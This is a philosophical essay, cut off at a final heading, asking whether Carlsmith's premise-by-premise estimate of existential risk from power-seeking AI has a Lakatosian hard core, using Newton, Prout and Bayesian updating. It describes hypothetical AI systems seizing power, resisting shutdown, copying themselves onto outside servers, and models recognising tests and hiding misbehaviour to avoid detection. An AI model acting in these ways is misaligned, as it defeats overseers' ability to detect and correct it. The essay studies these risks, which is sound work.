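# Does Carlsmith's premise-by-premise estimate of AI risk have a hard core?

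## Carlsmith's six premises and the question they raise

In April 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith released a long report on existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI), which is roughly the risk that people lose control of AI systems they build and lose the future as a result. He split the case for worry into six premises, gave each a probability, and multiplied them to get about a 5% chance of such a loss by 2070. He said he held all of these numbers lightly and expected them to change. This raises the question of whether anything in the argument stays fixed if the probability of every premise may change.

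Carlsmith wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, as part of its Worldview Investigations project. The views in it are his own, not the institution's. He writes in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he started there full-time at the beginning of 2019. *Joe Carlsmith*, a profile by the research organisation Forethought, lists a doctorate in philosophy from Oxford and a current job at the AI company Anthropic, where he works on the constitution, the document that sets out how its model Claude should behave. A year after the report came out, he covered the same material in plainer language for a student audience at Harvard.

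### The terms

Carlsmith follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures human civilisation could realistically have. Human extinction would count, but a war that killed millions probably would not if civilisation recovered.

An AI system's behaviour is misaligned when its designers did not intend it and it comes from a problem with the system's objectives rather than a lack of skill. In *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, Carlsmith illustrates the difference with two employees. One gives a bad presentation, which is a failure of competence. The other is good at the wrong thing and steals the company's money in a clever way.

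Most misalignment would not threaten civilisation. Carlsmith's example is a system that runs an electrical grid for two towns and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends electricity to only one of them during certain storms. People could get hurt, but the damage would be limited. If the same system broke into outside computers to plan its deliveries better, or resisted the engineers who came to disconnect it, it would be seeking power, and he thinks this kind of misalignment could become existential. He expects it because power (money, computing capacity, not being switched off) helps with nearly any objective, so a system that plans well and has the wrong objective will often have a reason to acquire some. Such a system may also actively try to spread and to stop people from correcting it. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which spreads and is hard to clean up, but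 not because it is trying to be.

Only some AI systems could do this, so Carlsmith restricts the argument to what he calls APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world that is good enough to represent the effects of gaining or losing power over people. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, plans in this sense, but its model covers only the game, so it does not qualify. A system would qualify if it could run a large company better than any human executive and could predict what would follow if someone shut it down.

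His most technical term is "practically PS-aligned", where PS stands for power-seeking. A system is practically PS-aligned if it would not seek power in unintended ways on any input it would meet if deployed. This is a weaker demand than good behaviour in every possible situation. For example, a trading program might be disposed to copy itself onto outside servers if it found a password for them. If its operators keep every such password away from it, and nothing else it encounters leads it to seek power in unintended ways, the program is practically PS-aligned, though few people would call it safe. Developers can therefore meet the standard by changing what the system is disposed to do or by controlling the inputs it encounters.

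A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone who thinks rain tomorrow is a little more likely than not might have a credence of 0.6 that it will rain. A conditional probability is the probability of one claim assuming another is true. For example, the probability that the street will be wet tomorrow might be 35%, but about 95% *given that it rains*.

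### The premises

Here are the six premises with the credences Carlsmith gave them in 2021. Each credence after the first is conditional on all the earlier premises, and all six concern the period up to 2070.

1. Timelines, 65%. It will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems. Carlsmith relied here on his own forecast of AI progress, informed by expert opinion and by several Open Philanthropy studies, one of which gave more than 65% to "transformative" AI by the same date. Anything under about 10% struck him as weirdly confident.

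2. Incentives, 80%. There will be strong incentives to build APS systems. Planning and an understanding of the wider world seem useful for a great many jobs that people want AI to do. The missing 20% is mostly for the possibility that collections of narrow, specialised systems will do those jobs just as well.

3. Alignment difficulty, 40%. It will be much harder to build APS systems that are practically PS-aligned than to build ones that are not, but that still look attractive enough to deploy. In machine learning, developers select systems for measurable good behaviour and do not directly control the objectives that result, which points towards difficulty. On the other side, Carlsmith thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might go a long way, and that ordinary testing would catch many bad systems before release.

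4. High-impact failures, 65%. Some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended ways and between them do more than $1 trillion of damage, in 2021 dollars. If the earlier premises are true, he expected the less responsible developers to deploy risky systems and the others to feel pressure to follow. He stopped at 65% partly because he also expected a good number of warning shots, meaning early and limited failures that alert people to a danger before it becomes uncontrollable.

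5. Disempowerment, 40%. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, a very long way from the end of human control, and the world might get its act together in between. But a world that had already let things go that far would, he thought, be in dire shape.

6. Catastrophe, 95%. This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith admitted to not having thought about this one very much. The remaining 5% leaves room for the possibility that AI systems which took control against our wishes would nonetheless make something good of the future.

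### The multiplication

The total is the product of the six:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

The probability that Timelines and Incentives are both true is 52%. It falls to 20.8% when Alignment difficulty is added, 13.5% with High-impact failures, 5.4% with Disempowerment, and 5.1% with Catastrophe. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised the report for the Alignment Newsletter (2021), called the premises conjunctive, meaning that all of them must be true for the argument to hold.

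Multiplying the credences is valid only because they are conditional. The probability of A and B together equals the probability of A times the probability of B *given A*. In the wet street example, if the chance of rain is 30% and the chance of a wet street given rain is 95%, the chance of both is 30% times 95%, or 28.5%. Multiplying by the overall 35% chance of a wet street would instead give 10.5%, which would be right only if rain had no bearing on whether streets are wet.

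The same mistake becomes much larger with six steps. If we assume for simplicity that each of Carlsmith's premises can be true only if all the earlier ones are, the plain probability of High-impact failures is 13.5%, not 65%, since a world that never builds APS systems can't have a trillion-dollar failure of them. By the same reasoning, the plain probability of Disempowerment is 5.4%. Multiplying all six plain probabilities gives about one in 38,000, which is meaningless because it counts the doubt about Timelines six times.

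The individual numbers are therefore easy to misread. The 40% for Alignment difficulty is Carlsmith's credence that alignment will be hard if people can build APS systems and strongly want to, not his overall credence that it will be hard. A critic who thinks such systems are a century away disagrees with the 65% for Timelines, but that view alone doesn't conflict with the other numbers.

The product also differs slightly from his overall estimate, the total probability he gives to an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. Such a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false (somebody might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive), and he would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. In March 2022 Carlsmith told the Harvard audience that his estimate had risen to above 10%, and he gave the same figure when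 he shortened the report for the Oxford University Press volume *Essays on Longtermism*.

### What the numbers are for

Carlsmith did not offer these figures as forecasts that a prediction market could use. People in such a market trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the event must be defined strictly enough for a referee to decide afterwards whether it did. Carlsmith said that "strong incentives" and "much harder" are too vague for that. His own central estimate varied between about 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he was thinking about most. He also told the Harvard students that he could get up to 40% or higher, and in other moods quite low.

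Carlsmith said he wrote the numbers down to communicate his best guesses and to make disagreement more productive. A phrase like "significant risk" can cover both a 2% chance and a 50% chance, so two people who use it may never find out that they disagree. A reader who accepts every estimate except the 40% for Alignment difficulty, and would put it at 80%, gets a total of about 10%, and both sides then know which premise to argue about. Carlsmith encouraged readers to substitute their own numbers in this way.

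That seems a reasonable use of probabilities, but it complicates the question of what is fixed, because a number makes a claim look more open to evidence than it may be. If nobody can say which observations would show that aligning a system is "much harder" than building a tempting misaligned one, then moving from 40% to 30% or 60% can reflect a change of mind as easily as a response to new evidence.

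### Two possible answers

One answer to the opening question is that the argument has no hard core, only separate claims that are each open to revision. Much of what Carlsmith says supports this reading. He explained that he chose 2070 as a reminder that "these are claims you will live to see falsified or confirmed". He wrote in the report that he would feel a lot less worried, at least about the next half-century, if he learned that one or more of the premises were false. His estimate is also the product of the six premises' probabilities, so if any one of them is zero, the estimate is zero.

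The other answer is that something remains protected even though every listed premise has a revisable number. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos used "hard core" to mean the claims that members of a research programme decide not to give up when predictions fail. An argument could conceivably have a hard core that its list of premises leaves out, and there are signs of this in Carlsmith's case too. He closed both the report and the talk by setting the specific figures aside and restating the conclusion that the risk is disturbingly real and the issue very serious. He also gave no number to what he calls the backdrop picture behind the six premises, the general view that intelligent agency is a powerful force and that building agents much smarter than people is playing with fire.

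Those signs do not settle much by themselves. A conclusion might survive a move from 5% to 1%, or to 10%, because its holder shields it, or because almost anyone would find even a 1% chance of losing the entire future alarming, in which case it needs no shielding. Telling these explanations apart requires looking at how evidence affects the individual premises, so it matters whether the premises can be tested separately.

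A premise is separately testable if evidence can raise or lower its probability without first settling the others. Timelines passes this test easily, because it isn't conditional on any other premise and progress in AI bears on it directly. A later premise can also pass, even though it supposes that the earlier ones are true. An engineer can learn a lot about whether a bridge would hold in a flood without waiting for a flood. Similarly, how governments and companies respond to small AI failures is some evidence about Disempowerment, which supposes a very large failure.

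A premise can be separately testable and still depend on the others. Carlsmith explained his 40% for Alignment difficulty partly by saying that fifty years is a long time to make progress on controlling what AI systems aim at. If APS systems arrive well before 2070, the credence in Timelines goes up, and he loses part of his reason for keeping Alignment difficulty as low as 40%. The same news can therefore raise the probability of both premises, and with them the estimated risk of catastrophe.

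## What a hard core is, and how to tell whether an argument has one

Imre Lakatos (1922–1974) was a Hungarian-born philosopher who taught at the London School of Economics, in the same department as Karl Popper. Popper held that a theory is scientific only if its supporters can say in advance what observation would make them give it up. Lakatos thought that good scientists often fail this standard. Lakatos (1973) argued in *Science and Pseudoscience*, a BBC radio talk, that scientists do not abandon a theory merely because facts contradict it. They look for another hypothesis to explain the discrepancy, and if they can't find one, they put the problem aside and work on a different one. He wanted to explain why this can be reasonable and when it stops being reasonable.

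### The scheme

Lakatos gave his full answer in a long chapter of Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970). It starts from a point of logic. Newton's three laws of motion and his law of gravitation do not tell an astronomer what she will see tonight. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains, she also needs assumptions about where the planets are, how heavy they are and how fast they move. Call the laws C and everything else B, including her assumptions about how telescopes work and how the atmosphere bends light. If together they predict an observation O, and O does not happen, the reasoning goes:

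If C and B are both true, then O.
Not O.
Therefore C and B are not both true.

She can't tell from this whether to blame C or B (this is Duhem's problem), so she has to choose. According to Lakatos, people who work in the same research programme have already made part of this choice by agreeing not to blame C, which he called the hard core. They change B, the protective belt, as often as they need to.

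Lakatos called the rule against blaming the core the negative heuristic. A heuristic is a rule of thumb for doing research. A programme also has a positive heuristic, a partly worked-out set of hints for improving the protective belt. According to Lakatos, Newton began with one point-like planet going round a fixed, point-like sun. His own third law ruled out a fixed sun, so he let both bodies move around their common centre of gravity. Later he added more planets, gave the bodies size, set them spinning and let the planets pull on one another. No observation forced the early changes. Newton knew that his first models were false and roughly what he would replace them with.

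Since anyone can save a theory by changing something else, Lakatos needed a way to tell good changes from bad ones. A change is theoretically progressive if the new version predicts some surprising fact that the old one did not. It is empirically progressive if some of those predictions come true. A series of changes that meets both conditions is progressive, and any other series is degenerating. Marxism was one of his examples of degeneration. Marxists had predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialised society, and they came up with an explanation only after it happened in Russia.

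Lakatos asked that every change to a research programme add new predictions, but he asked only that observations confirm some of them now and then. But if a programme stops predicting new facts, he wrote, its members may have to abandon the hard core itself.

### Neptune and Vulcan

LSE's *The Logic of Discovery*, a set of lecture notes, introduces Lakatos with the discovery of Neptune. In the first half of the nineteenth century, Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted, given the other known planets. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England both assumed that the laws were right and the list of planets was incomplete. They calculated what orbit an unseen planet would need to pull Uranus off course by the observed amount. Le Verrier sent his result to the Berlin Observatory, and on the evening it arrived in September 1846, astronomers there found Neptune within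 one degree of the position he had calculated.

Le Verrier and Adams kept the hard core and gave up an assumption in the belt, that no other planet was disturbing Uranus. The new assumption was more informative because it implied that there was a planet at a spot where nobody had any other reason to expect one. Astronomers looked and found it there, so the change was progressive in both of Lakatos's senses.

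Le Verrier then tried the same thing with Mercury. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts a little with each orbit. According to MacTutor, a website on the history of mathematics, the shift is 574 arcseconds per century, and the pull of the other planets explains all but 43 of them, or about a hundredth of a degree. In 1859 Le Verrier proposed that some unseen mass closer to the Sun was responsible. According to PBS's *The Ninth Planet That Wasn't*, he worried that somebody would have noticed a single planet that large during a total eclipse, so he suggested a group of asteroids instead. Then a country doctor reported seeing a small spot cross the Sun. Le Verrier visited him, came away convinced, worked out an orbit for the new planet and named it Vulcan.

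The planet Vulcan did not exist. The historians William Sheehan and Tony Misch tell the story in the journal issue that Ridpath (2016) introduced in *From the Editor*. Astronomers searched for Vulcan during the eclipses of 1860, 1868 and 1869 and saw nothing. In 1878 James Craig Watson, observing from a remote railway stop in Wyoming, mistakenly thought he had found it. Albert Einstein explained Mercury's motion in 1915 with general relativity, the theory that replaced Newton's.

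The Vulcan hypothesis was a respectable attempt to save Newton's laws, and it failed only because the planet did not exist. Like the Neptune hypothesis, it predicted where astronomers would find a new planet, so it was theoretically progressive. In both cases, Le Verrier trusted the laws and suspected the list of planets, and he could not have known from that decision alone that it would succeed with Uranus and fail with Mercury. Protecting a hard core is therefore not a mistake in itself, and showing that Carlsmith's argument has one would not show that the argument is bad.

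### Protection by decision

Lakatos's most distinctive claim is that the hard core is irrefutable because people decide to treat it that way. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968), an earlier version of the chapter, he contrasts this with claims that are irrefutable because of their logical form. For example, no observation could refute "every illness has some cause", since a doctor who finds no cause can always say that she hasn't found it yet. By contrast, it is easy to describe orbits that would count against Newton's law of gravitation, but its supporters protected it anyway.

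Lakatos illustrated the attitude with an imaginary planet that strays from its predicted path. A Newtonian suggests that a small unknown planet is disturbing it. When telescopes find nothing, he suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding the small planet. When a satellite finds no cloud, he questions the theory behind the satellite's instruments. He never considers that gravity might work differently. Lakatos thought this could be excellent science, as long as each new suggestion could be checked and some of them turned out to be right.

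"Decision" may make the process sound more deliberate than it is. Lakatos said that a hard core forms slowly, through trial and error. He also seems less strict about protecting the core in a passage that appears in the 1978 reprint in *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*. There he imagines three groups of astronomers who each blame a planet's departure from its predicted path on a different thing, one of them being the theory of gravitation. He declines to call any of the groups unreasonable, and recommends trying to replace every ingredient and keeping whichever replacement proves progressive. This is hard to reconcile with a rule against changing the core, unless the rule is about what to try first and for how long.

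Another objection is historical. Allan (2016), in *Imre Lakatos*, draws on work by Alan Musgrave to argue that not every Newtonian protected the core by decision. Newton's law says that gravity weakens with the square of the distance, and the LSE notes mention attempts to explain Mercury by making that exponent slightly larger than 2. Allan suggests that Newtonians who resisted such changes had an ordinary reason, which was that a different exponent would have fitted Mercury but left the law itself unexplained. An exponent of exactly 2 has a geometric explanation. The area of a sphere grows with the square of its radius, so anything that spreads evenly from a point, such as light or heat, weakens at that rate.

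If Allan is right, some of what looks like protection was good judgement. This makes hard cores difficult to identify, because a claim that people keep for good reasons can look the same, for decades, as one they have decided never to give up.

### What a hard core is not

It is easy to mistake confidence in a claim for protection of it. Someone who is 99% sure that her brother is at home isn't protecting that belief if she gives it up the moment he calls from the airport. People can also protect a claim without being confident in it. Lakatos pointed out that Newton never believed that bodies attract each other at a distance, although Newton's programme had the law of gravitation at its core.

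A definition is also safe from evidence, but because it makes no claim about the world. Carlsmith's definition of an APS system, for example, can be more or less useful but can't be false. People can, however, protect a claim by redefining its words. In 1815 the physician William Prout proposed that the atomic weight of every pure element is a whole number, taking hydrogen as 1. When chlorine came out at 35.5, Prout's supporters answered that the samples were not pure. This answer would have been empty if "pure" had simply meant "having a whole-number weight". It wasn't, because they worked on better methods of purification.

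Prout's supporters also assumed, without noticing, that chemical methods can separate any two pure elements. Chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom that differ in weight but behave identically in chemical reactions, so chemical purification could not have separated them. Ernest Rutherford's school worked out the general point only after 1910. The assumption had survived for most of a century without anyone deciding to protect it. Once someone states such an assumption, the people who relied on it may drop it readily, or they may start defending it, in which case it could become part of a hard core.

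Finally, a shared topic is not a hard core, because a topic is closer to a question than to a claim, and a question can't be refuted. Almost everyone at a conference on earthquake safety thinks that earthquakes deserve attention, because people who think otherwise don't attend. That explains the agreement without anyone shielding a claim from evidence. A topic can still influence what people find. Lakatos discussed the philosopher Joseph Agassi's idea of frameworks that draw scientists' attention to some problems and away from others, and a long report on power-seeking AI is likely to have some of that effect on its readers.

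### Four tests

Lakatos's account suggests four questions to ask about a claim, though he offered no procedure for finding hard cores. Each "yes" is some evidence that the claim belongs to a hard core.

1. Blame. When a prediction fails, do the claim's holders always blame something else, as a policy? A physics teacher whose pupils keep getting results that contradict Ohm's law will blame the wiring every time, and she will be right. She would be protecting the law only if she said the same about careful measurements that good laboratories had repeated.

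2. Abandonment. Would giving up the claim end the programme? An astronomer who adds a planet to the list is still a Newtonian. If he gives up the laws of motion and gravitation, he isn't.

3. Credence. Does the claim lack a credence that evidence could move? Lakatos rejected probabilistic accounts of science and would not have put it this way, but the question is essential for an argument made of probabilities. A published number does not settle it, since the author might keep the same number whatever happened. A missing number doesn't settle it either. Few drivers have a stated probability that their car will start tomorrow, and they all change their minds when it doesn't.

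4. Direction. Do the claim's holders count evidence for it and disregard evidence against it? In a footnote in the Lakatos and Musgrave volume, Lakatos described a scientist whom nature's YES encourages and whose work its NO does not discourage. One way to check is to take each observation that people have cited in support of the claim and ask whether they would have counted the opposite observation against it.

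A "yes" on one question is not enough to identify a hard core. A topic will usually get a "yes" on Abandonment. For example, a conference on earthquake safety ends if everyone stops caring about earthquakes. A definition gets a "yes" on Credence. A well-supported law may seem to get a "yes" on Blame until someone produces strong evidence against it.

### Trying the tests on two cases

If a weather forecaster's computer model gives a 70% chance of rain on each of a hundred days and it rains on only fifty of them, she may first suspect the rain gauges. If the gauges are fine, she will correct the model or switch to one with a better record. She has no policy of blaming other things, and weather forecasting continues even if she replaces the model. Her trust in the model depends on its record, which can improve or get worse. The answer to all four questions is therefore "no".

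The forecaster also assumes that energy is conserved, and no number of wrong forecasts would make her doubt it. She treats her model and the physics behind it differently, so asking the Blame question about "weather forecasting" as a whole would give a muddled answer. The tests therefore have to be applied to one claim at a time. Even when tested separately, conservation of energy looks more like Ohm's law in the classroom than like a hard core. Forecasters are right to blame their models first, because a bad forecast is very weak evidence against a law that physicists have tested much better.

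The result for Newton's laws before 1900 is quite different. When Uranus and then Mercury departed from their predicted orbits, most astronomers blamed something other than the laws. Giving up the laws would have ended the Newtonian programme, though it is less clear that a tiny change to one exponent would have. Astronomers did not put probabilities on the laws, and PBS describes a real violation of them as unthinkable to Newton's followers. On Direction, astronomers celebrated the discovery of Neptune as a triumph for Newton but did not treat the failure to find Vulcan as a comparable defeat.

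Three of these answers need qualifying. The people who proposed changing the exponent were willing to blame the law of gravitation, so not everyone followed the policy, and evidence had apparently changed their opinion of the law. Astronomers also had a reasonable excuse for treating Vulcan more leniently than Neptune, because nobody had a better theory before Einstein, and Lakatos held that a theory is not refuted until a better one appears. The fairest conclusion is that Newtonian mechanics had a hard core which most of its practitioners protected and some did not, and arguments about AI risk may be at least as mixed.

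### Can one report be a research programme?

On a strict reading of Lakatos, Carlsmith's estimate does not have a hard core. Lakatos said that only a series of theories can be scientific or unscientific, and that applying the word to a single theory is a category mistake. His examples developed over decades and involved many people, whereas Carlsmith's report is one person's assessment at one time. A later version with different probabilities makes it a series in the relevant sense only if that version also predicts something the earlier one did not.

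A single publication can nonetheless begin a programme, as Prout's anonymous paper did. He wrote that he hoped someone would examine his idea and "verify or refute its conclusions", and other chemists spent the next century doing so. Carlsmith similarly invites readers to put in their own numbers. Whether his report began a programme depends on what other people went on to do with it.

Lakatos first presents Prout as knowing about the awkward measurements and explaining them away as impurities. He then admits in a footnote that this is "rational reconstruction rather than actual history". The real Prout denied that there were any awkward measurements and thought that chlorine weighed exactly 36. Lakatos had given him the strategy that a good Proutian ought to have had. Someone looking for a hard core in Carlsmith's report could easily make the same mistake and attribute to him a commitment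 he never made. Allan makes a related complaint, that researchers can identify a hard core only in hindsight and have no clear rules for doing it.

The wider body of work on misaligned AI, which includes Carlsmith's report, is a better candidate for a research programme. Many people have worked on it for years, and their experiments produce results that could surprise them. Lakatos applied the term to Marxism and Freudian psychology as well as to physics, so the subject matter does not rule it out. But even if other researchers protect a claim as the field's hard core, Carlsmith might not.

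It seems best to drop the idea that the report is a research programme but keep the four tests, which are about how people treat a claim and can apply to one person. Lakatos's standard of progress is less useful here, because it depends on surprising predictions that can be checked, and the report's main result is a probability for one event by 2070. For the tests to work, "programme" in the Abandonment question has to mean the argument and the concern it supports. The question is then whether Carlsmith would still have a case for worrying about power-seeking AI if he gave up the claim.

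Put this way, Abandonment gives a "yes" for several of Carlsmith's premises, because his case would collapse without them, even though he treats their probabilities as provisional. In Newton's programme, people protected the claims that everything depended on from refutation, but a premise in Carlsmith's argument can be indispensable to the conclusion and still be open to evidence.

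## Whether a claim held with a probability can be protected

There is a simple argument that a claim held with a probability can't be protected. Evidence can change any credence except 0 or 1, and none of the six credences that Carlsmith gave in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is above 95%. If this argument is right, he has protected none of his premises.

The argument relies on Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a credence on new evidence. The rule is simplest with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A person multiplies her old odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a woman is 99% sure that she locked her front door, so her odds are 99 to 1. She comes home and finds the door open, which she thinks is 100 times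 as probable if she forgot to lock it as if she locked it. The likelihood ratio is 1/100, so her odds fall to 99 to 100 and her credence to just under 50%. If she had been 100% sure, her odds would have been infinite, and they would have stayed infinite when divided by 100.

This is correct, but it shows only that evidence *could* change a credence. If the likelihood ratio is 1, the odds don't change. A man might give a 50% probability to there being a ghost in his attic, and also think that ghosts make no noise, move nothing and don't show up on cameras. No number of quiet nights will change his credence, even though 50% seems open-minded. To find out whether someone is protecting a claim, we need to know what she would expect to see if it were false, as well as how confident she is.

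The ghost is an extreme case. More often, people make a prediction that could fail, and if it does, they have to decide which of their assumptions to blame.

### How a theory can survive a failed prediction

Logic alone does not solve Duhem's problem. Bayesians, who hold that a rational person's degrees of belief follow the rules of probability, think they can do better. Someone can be much more confident in a theory than in an auxiliary, an extra assumption needed to derive a prediction from the theory. A failed prediction may then lower their confidence in each by very different amounts.

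The standard example is the Moon, which astronomers had noticed was very gradually speeding up. Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that Newton's theory predicted the observed acceleration, and astronomers took this as a triumph. Then Adams, one of the two men who had predicted Neptune, found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics. The corrected prediction no longer matched the observations, but astronomers treated this as a minor embarrassment. They decided that influences they had assumed were negligible, such as the friction of the tides, must be large enough to matter.

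The philosopher Jon Dorling published a Bayesian analysis of this episode in 1979. He imagined a typical astronomer with a credence of 0.9 in Newton's theory and 0.6 in the assumption about the tides. According to *The Duhem Problem* (2018), a thesis chapter, the mismatch lowers these credences to 0.8976 and 0.003. If Laplace had been right, they would have risen to 0.996 and 0.964. So success would have cut the probability that Newton was wrong from 10% to 0.4%, while failure raised it only to about 10.2%.

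This is awkward for the Direction test, because the astronomers did seem to count evidence for Newton and disregard evidence against him, and on Dorling's numbers they were reasonable to do so. But Dorling did not mean to excuse the practice in general. *The Duhem Problem* quotes him as saying that he wanted to attack Lakatos's "cavalier attitude" to refutations. In 1979 he thought people could disregard a failed prediction only under strict conditions, including that the theory was much more likely true than false and that no plausible rival could readily explain the result.

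### The Prout example

Colin Howson and Peter Urbach applied Dorling's method to Prout's hypothesis in their book *Scientific Reasoning* (1989). The core is the claim that atomic weights are whole-number multiples of hydrogen's. The auxiliary is the claim that chemists' measurements were accurate enough to reveal the exact weights. The failed prediction is an early measurement of chlorine at 35.83, where Prout's hypothesis required 36. (The figure of 35.5 came later.)

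Howson and Urbach gave the core a credence of 0.9 and the auxiliary 0.6, and treated them as independent. If both are true, a measurement of 35.83 is impossible. If the core is false, the weight could be anything, and 35.83 is one of about a hundred two-decimal values between 35 and 36, so 0.01 seems a fair probability for it. If the core is true and the measurements are a bit off, values close to 36 are more likely than others, which might double the probability of 35.83 to 0.02.

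| Case | Credence before | Probability of measuring 35.83 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core and auxiliary both true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| Core true, auxiliary false | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.0072 |
| Core false, auxiliary true | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.0006 |
| Both false | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.0004 |

The products add up to 0.0082. The new credence in the core is its share of that total, 0.0072 / 0.0082, or about 0.88. The new credence in the auxiliary is 0.0006 / 0.0082, or about 0.07. *The Duhem Problem* reports the same results. If the core starts at 0.7, the same method gives 0.65 for the core and 0.21 for the auxiliary, which also match the paper's figures.

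The measurement rules out the top row, which was the most probable, so the core and the auxiliary both lose 0.54. The core is still true in the second row, which is now by far the most probable. Of the remaining rows, the auxiliary is true only in the third, where the measurements are accurate and Prout is wrong, and a chemist who was 90% sure of Prout already thought that unlikely.

*The Duhem Problem* objects that chemists on the Continent were sceptical of Prout's hypothesis from the start, so the 90% figure describes English opinion at best. A sceptic who gave the hypothesis 0.3 would end up at 0.26, and would still have a credence of 0.45 in the measurements. The sceptic and the believer both obey the rules of probability, but they disagree about what probably went wrong. Since Prout's hypothesis was false, the sceptic was closer to the truth, though this doesn't make the believer irrational.

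### Why rivals matter

Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, showed that confidence in a theory matters less to its protection than he had first thought. He swapped the numbers in his Moon example, so that the astronomer starts with a probability of 0.6 for Newton's theory and 0.9 for the tidal assumption. Newton's theory still falls only to 0.56, while the tidal assumption falls to 0.067.

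Dorling's argument depends mostly on an estimate about the rival theories. He supposed that an astronomer who imagined Newton was wrong would give only about 2% of her credence to theories on which the Moon would speed up by itself. Since the result counted about as heavily against Newton's rivals as against Newton, it gave her little reason to switch to one of them.

If the rivals had predicted the result, Newton's theory would have lost more than a little of its probability, though still less than the tidal assumption. The theory's odds would be multiplied by 0.4, the probability that the tidal assumption is false, and so drop from 9 to 1 to 3.6 to 1. The theory's probability would fall from 0.9 to 0.78, and the tidal assumption's from 0.6 to 0.13.

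Dorling contrasts Newton with Marx, who predicted that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism. They rose instead. A Marxist could say that employers were kinder than expected, but almost every rival theory had predicted the rise without assuming that employers would be kind, so the failed prediction seriously damaged Marx's theory.

### An example with AI

The numbers in this example are invented, and are only meant to show how the reasoning works.

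Let H be the claim that capable AI agents seek power by default, which is a simpler claim related to Carlsmith's Alignment difficulty premise. Let A be the claim that today's models are capable enough to show such behaviour if H is true. A researcher gives H a credence of 0.7 and treats A as independent of it. She then tests a model, and it behaves well. She thinks this result had a probability of 0.1 if H and A are both true, and 0.9 otherwise.

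Suppose she gives A only 0.3. The probability that H and A are both true is 0.21, and the probability that H is true and A is false is 0.49. The probability of good behaviour is 0.21 × 0.1 + 0.79 × 0.9 = 0.732. The probability that H is true and the model behaves well is 0.21 × 0.1 + 0.49 × 0.9 = 0.462. Dividing the second number by the first gives her a new credence in H of 0.63. This is only slightly below her original 0.7, because she already doubted that the model was capable of behaving badly.

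If she gives A a probability of 0.9, the same result lowers her credence in H to 0.32. If instead models can tell when someone is testing them, good behaviour has a probability of perhaps 0.8 even when H and A are both true, and her credence in H falls only to 0.68. The last column of this table gives her credence in H if the model had misbehaved.

| Credence in A | Probability of good behaviour if H and A are true | H after good behaviour | H after misbehaviour |
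|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.82 |

People who doubt H expected good behaviour all along, so this case resembles Marx's more than Newton's. The first row protects H only because the researcher doubts A, and more tests of the same kind won't lower H much. Even if good behaviour were impossible when H and A are both true, observing it would only rule out that combination, leaving H at 0.49 / 0.79, or 0.62. Evidence about A can make much more difference. If she became certain that the models were capable enough, one well-behaved model would lower H from 0.7 to 0.21.

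This is a problem for the common reply to worries about subjective starting points that enough evidence will bring everyone to agree. Evidence does that only if it can separate the hypotheses people disagree about. Two researchers with different opinions of H could watch harmless models behave well for years and gain almost no evidence that would narrow their disagreement.

### The argument about fewer warning shots

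The third row of the table is a crude version of a point in Carlsmith's report. Carlsmith expects weaker systems to misbehave more openly, since they are worse at predicting what people will notice. He calls such warning shots important evidence about how well alignment methods are working. But he also expects fewer of them as systems become more capable, whether or not the methods have improved, because the systems will get better at predicting which attempts to gain power people would detect and stop. People might then wrongly conclude that they had solved the earlier problems. Similarly, unless developers understand and control what a system is aiming at, they may learn much less than they would like from good test results, even on tests designed to catch deception.

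Someone who uses probabilities consistently can't count both good behaviour and misbehaviour by models as evidence for H. Her credence in H before she sees how models behave has to equal the average of her possible credences afterwards, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is. In all three rows of the table, that average is 0.7. If misbehaviour would raise her credence, good behaviour has to lower it at least a little. Dorling makes the same point about experiments in general, that nobody can design one which supports her theory whatever the result. A suspicious reader could object that the worry seems to be confirmed either way, because models that misbehave are dangerous and models that behave well are hiding it. Someone who reasoned like that would fail the Direction test, but she would also be using probabilities inconsistently.

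The table also shows that appealing to test awareness weakens the evidence in both directions. Good behaviour lowers the probability of H to 0.68 instead of 0.32, and misbehaviour raises it to only 0.82 instead of 0.95. On these numbers, a researcher who discounts reassuring results because they are weak evidence should also give less weight to alarming ones. This does not hold for every set of numbers, but some version of the trade-off is unavoidable. Carlsmith's wording is consistent with this, since learning "much less" than we would like still means learning something.

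The argument's date also counts in his favour. He published it in 2021, when he thought the systems of the day were too simple to produce the most worrying kinds of warning shot, so he could hardly have invented it to explain away years of reassuring results. The weakest point is a footnote, where he says that open misbehaviour could be very brief, or might never happen, if systems learn to avoid getting caught at about the same time as they learn that power is useful. This may well be true, but someone confident of it would have no reason to expect warning shots at any stage, and could not be much surprised by their absence.

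### Fair explanation or excuse?

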